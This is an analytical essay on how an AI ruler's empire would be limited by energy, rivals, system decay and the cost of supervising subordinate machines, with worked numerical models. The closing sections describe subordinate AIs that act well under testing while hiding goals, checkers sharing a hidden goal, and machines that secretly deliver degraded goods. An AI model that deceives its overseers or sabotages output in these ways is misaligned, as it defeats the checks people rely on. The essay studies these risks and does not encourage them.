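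Growth on Earth must stop eventually, because machines give off heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, see thermodynamics as the final limit on computing. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach a limit on waste heat in 67 years, and adds that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then. At Binder's rate of 0.59, the same amount of growth would take 17 years. After that, the ruler would have to divide a fixed supply of energy among everything it wanted to do.

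### A budget without money

A ruler who never uses money still has to balance an account for each resource:

output + stocks used up = upkeep + checking + weapons + new machines + everything else

Checking is the work of making sure subordinate machines do what the ruler wants. The ruler needs separate accounts for energy, steel, computing and other resources, because a surplus of one may not make up for a shortage of another. For example, extra electricity cannot immediately replace missing computer chips if a new chip factory takes two years to build.

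An AI ruler with automated production could face a fiscal squeeze even without soldiers, coins or creditors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100 units of energy a year and uses 35 for upkeep, 10 for checking, 25 for weapons and 30 for new machines. An enemy attacks, and weapons now take 70. Even if the ruler builds no new machines, it needs 115 units, so it skips 15 units of upkeep. If each unit of skipped upkeep cuts the next year's energy by one unit, it has 85 units in the second year and must skip 30 units of upkeep. In the third year it has 55 units and is 60 short, which is more than its entire upkeep, so it must cut weapons production during the war.

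The ruler in this example has in effect borrowed from its own future. Diverting machines from building more machines does something similar. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59, 100 machines left to multiply would become 180 in a year and 325 in two, so taking them for the army is like borrowing at 80 per cent a year, whereas Philip II's bankers typically charged him 14 per cent. The faster an automated economy can grow, the more growth it loses by diverting machines to a war.

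Large stocks of fuel and spare parts would help an AI ruler avoid a squeeze, as would an economy that normally produced far more than it needed. The ruler could then avoid one for a very long time if nothing forced it to use up the reserve.

### What becomes of the old pressures?

An AI ruler would have no payroll if machines also did the mining, building and repairs. Nobody would be waiting for back pay, the usual reason for a mutiny. Donatives, the emperors' cash gifts to their troops, would probably end too, because an AI ruler might never need a successor and would have no reason to give presents to machines without goals of their own.

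But an army of machines can still change sides. An enemy might hack it, or a developer might have given it a secret loyalty to someone else. Forethought warns that if a single AI project designs most military systems, they may share weaknesses, so one attacker could seize many of them at once. A Roman usurper had to win over each army separately. The Intelligence Curse notes that software can enforce orders more strictly than custom can, but that a coup would need the cooperation of fewer people. It leaves open whether coups would become easier or harder overall.

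An AI ruler that owned everything it needed would not have to bargain with taxpayers. Philip II stopped paying his creditors in 1575 and waited two years for the cities of Castile to agree to higher taxes, whereas an AI could reassign its factories in an afternoon. People in its territory could still sabotage power lines or hide from its patrols, so it would need machines to guard against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest much harder, which would reduce the number of machines needed for guarding, though some would still be required.

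Creditors would matter to an AI ruler only if someone else had something to lend. Two AI rulers could lend each other energy or chips, and one that defaulted might find it hard to borrow again, as the kings of Spain did in the seventeenth century.

A ruler doesn't need coin to get work from machines it owns, and debasing coin would only confuse its own accounts. However, a subordinate AI could similarly lower the quality of what it supplies to the ruler. If ordered to deliver a million drones, it might fit them with weaker batteries, leaving the ruler with fewer usable drones than its records showed. Soviet factories often met their targets by producing poor goods.

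Qing emperors waited days for news from the provinces, but a signal now crosses the world in a fraction of a second, so a ruler could watch a remote province almost as closely as the capital. Ore, fuel and spare parts still travel slowly, though, and enemies can jam signals. Long delays would also return in space, where a radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

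Rivals remain a problem, because anything that makes one ruler's army cheaper can do the same for its enemies.

### The circular empire with machines

The circular empire gives a rough idea of how these changes affect size. As before, r is the yearly output of a square mile, and c sets how steeply the cost of a mile of frontier rises with the radius. The first row below is the original empire. Radii are in miles and the surplus is in millions of units a year.

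| Change | r | c | Best radius | Break-even radius | Surplus at best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 25 |
| Output doubles | 12 | 0.001 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 201 |
| Output doubles, defence costs half as much | 12 | 0.0005 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 804 |
| Output doubles, and so do rivals' forces | 12 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Output doubles, rivals' forces grow fourfold | 12 | 0.004 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

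Higher output and cheaper defence both move the limit outward. With both changes, the best radius is 8,000 miles, and a flat circle with that radius covers about as much area as the whole surface of the Earth. A ruler in this position would control the whole planet before reaching the limit, and would then have no frontier costs.

An AI ruler would still have to guard its territory. Suppose each square mile produces r units of output, and guarding it uses g units for every mile between it and the capital. Land then produces at least as much as its guarding uses only within r/g miles of the capital. With r = 12 and g = 0.001, that distance is 12,000 miles, almost as far from the capital as anywhere on Earth can be. If guarding uses twice as much output, the limit falls to 6,000 miles. Automation could lower g so far that the limit never matters on Earth, but a ruler that settled other planets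 could eventually reach it.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of rivals. If an enemy's forces double, each mile of frontier needs twice as much defence, so the best radius stays the same despite the higher output. If those forces quadruple, the ruler does best by giving up three-quarters of its land.

### Three kinds of AI ruler

How much of the old fiscal squeeze an AI ruler would face depends mostly on whether it buys from humans and whether it has armed rivals. The table compares an AI that still buys from humans, one that needs no humans but has armed rivals, and one that needs no humans and has no rivals. An AI that bought from humans and had rivals would face the pressures in the first two columns.

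| Old pressure | Buys from humans | Armed rivals | No rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Wages for work machines cannot do | None | None |
| Mutiny and donatives | Strikes, and payments to prevent them | Machines that an enemy has hacked | Disloyal machines with no outside help |
| Taxpayers | Bargaining with people who have scarce skills | None | None |
| Creditors | Loans and trade credit | Loans from other rulers, less growth | Less growth |
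| Coin | Money that people will accept | Barter or an agreed unit | False reports from subordinates |
| Distance | Slow deliveries | Slow deliveries, jamming | Slow deliveries, and signal delay in space |

An AI that still buys from humans would be in much the same position as a Roman or Spanish ruler. Binder thinks this stage would not hold back growth for long. If people had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then machines could probably do the rest. Until then, those workers would have strong bargaining power. If only a few factories could make the precision gears for robot joints, a strike there would stop the robot army from growing. The ruler would have to offer money, goods or protection, and if it paid in a currency it had debased, the workers would soon ask for more of it. The ruler could send robots to force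 them to work, but people can do skilled work badly on purpose, and it might not be able to tell.

An AI ruler facing armed rivals could not make up a shortfall by cutting wages or defaulting on bonds, because it would have neither. It could only cut back on growth, upkeep or checking, or give up territory, which would strengthen the enemy that took it. Its empire could therefore still break up by losing land to a rival, and a fully automated war might cause this faster than any mutiny over pay.

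An AI with no rivals could decide how much to do, so its necessary spending could stay far below its output. It could still have less than it wanted, especially if its goal were to build or compute as much as possible. But this would not be a fiscal squeeze, because it could still cover its necessary spending, and there would be nobody to take its provinces. It would face a squeeze only if a disaster severely cut its output, or if some of its machines broke away and became a rival.

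### Why rivals can absorb any surplus

A simple model shows why higher output may not help a ruler with rivals. Two rulers each produce 100 units and decide how much to spend on weapons. The rest goes into a common pool, which they divide in proportion to their weapons. If both spend 10, the pool is 180 and each gets 90. If one raises its spending to 30, the pool shrinks to 160, but that ruler gets three-quarters of it, or 120, and the other gets 40. The other ruler then has good reason to spend more on weapons too.

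The two rulers stop changing their weapons spending when each spends 50 and gets 50. If one then raises its spending to 60, it gets 49.1, and if it cuts to 40, it gets 48.9, so neither gains by changing alone. If output grows tenfold for both, each spends 500, which is still half. With n equal rulers, the share of output spent on weapons is (n − 1)/n, or two-thirds with three rulers and four-fifths with five.

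The model leaves out growth, which adds another pressure. In the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, published by Forethought, Binder says competition makes it hard for a country to choose slow growth. He calculates that if two equal economies can grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large after two years. A ruler with rivals therefore has to choose between weapons it may need now and factories that could make more weapons later, and either choice leaves little for anything else.

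Rivalry does not always require this much spending. The United States spends about 3 per cent of GDP on defence, although it is far richer than in the 1950s and still has powerful rivals. Nuclear weapons let a country deter attack without matching every enemy tank, conquest brings a modern economy little profit, and voters want money spent on other things. An AI ruler would have no voters, and it might find conquest more profitable than a modern state does because it could use captured land, mines and solar farms without a willing workforce.

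Easier defence would reduce the pressure. If doubling a ruler's weapons made it only about 1.4 times as strong in the contest for the pool, two equal rulers would each spend a third of their output on weapons instead of half. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that their owners could keep them indefinitely. Rulers could then coexist for a long time while spending little on defence. A treaty would also help, since both rulers in the model are better off if they each spend 10 instead of 50. But each would have to be sure that the other had no hidden factories, and an automated factory has no workers who might reveal it.

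One ruler might also outgrow the others. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a ruler started with a tenth of world output and grew at 0.59 a year while everyone else grew at 0.03, it would overtake all of them together in about four years. In practice it would take longer, since Binder expects the existing economy to need several years to reach such growth. The other rulers would see this coming and might copy the leader's machines, or attack before the leader became too strong.

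### Would a large automated system decay?

Even with no rivals, an AI ruler might lose control of such a large system. Tainter argued that societies add layers of organisation until each new layer uses more resources than it brings in. Software also accumulates faults, and a small error in one part can spread to others. Over time, distant parts might follow different versions of the ruler's instructions and begin to act as separate states.

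Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that digital information need not drift. Suppose each copy of the ruler's instructions has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a year. If the ruler keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 0.001 per cent. The ruler can then replace any corrupt copies and start the next year with five good ones.

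This works very well against random errors, but less well against a flaw that all the copies share. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one attack or design fault corrupts every copy at once, adding more copies hardly helps. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the ruler needs a total risk below one in a million a year. The ancient empires that Arbesman studied had a yearly risk of about one in 220. We can't infer from them how long an AI could last, but they show how large an improvement the argument requires. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that AI could fix a society's arrangements in place for a very long time, called his case for this "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*.

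Perfect copies may also disagree. The Gallic emperors kept Roman law and titles but ruled a separate state. Two copies of an AI that share the goal of making the empire prosper could disagree about which of them should command, especially if an enemy had cut the link between them. A goal that specified which copy should rule would settle the question, unless an enemy destroyed that copy.

### What would it cost to check subordinate machines?

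A Qing emperor lost much of his revenue to officials he could not supervise. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not be corrupt or build up power of their own "if successfully controlled", but controlling them might be expensive.

If one checker can watch ten machines or ten other checkers, the ruler needs 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + ... checkers per machine, or about 11 for every 100 machines. If each can watch only two, the ruler needs as many checkers as machines. If each can watch only one, the number needed grows without limit, and the ruler must leave some machines unchecked.

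There are good reasons to expect the cost to be low. A ruler can copy a subordinate AI and test it in thousands of simulated situations, which no emperor could do with a magistrate. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and spot checks may be enough. The ruler can also give most machines very little intelligence. A drone that can only follow a route is unlikely to plan a revolt, although it may be useless once an enemy jams its signal.

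Subordinates that behave well during tests and wait for a better opportunity are harder to defend against. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained AI models to hide their goals this way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced systems to hide it better. Checkers that are copies of the machines they check may share their hidden goal. The three researchers recommend that governments build military AI with several independent developers. An AI ruler could maintain several separate designs, though this would take more computing and make each design more expensive.

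A ruler with no rivals can test every new design for years, but one at war may not have the time. The three researchers expect military competition to lead to rushed deployment. Rivals could therefore make disloyal machines more likely while also forcing the ruler to spend more on weapons.
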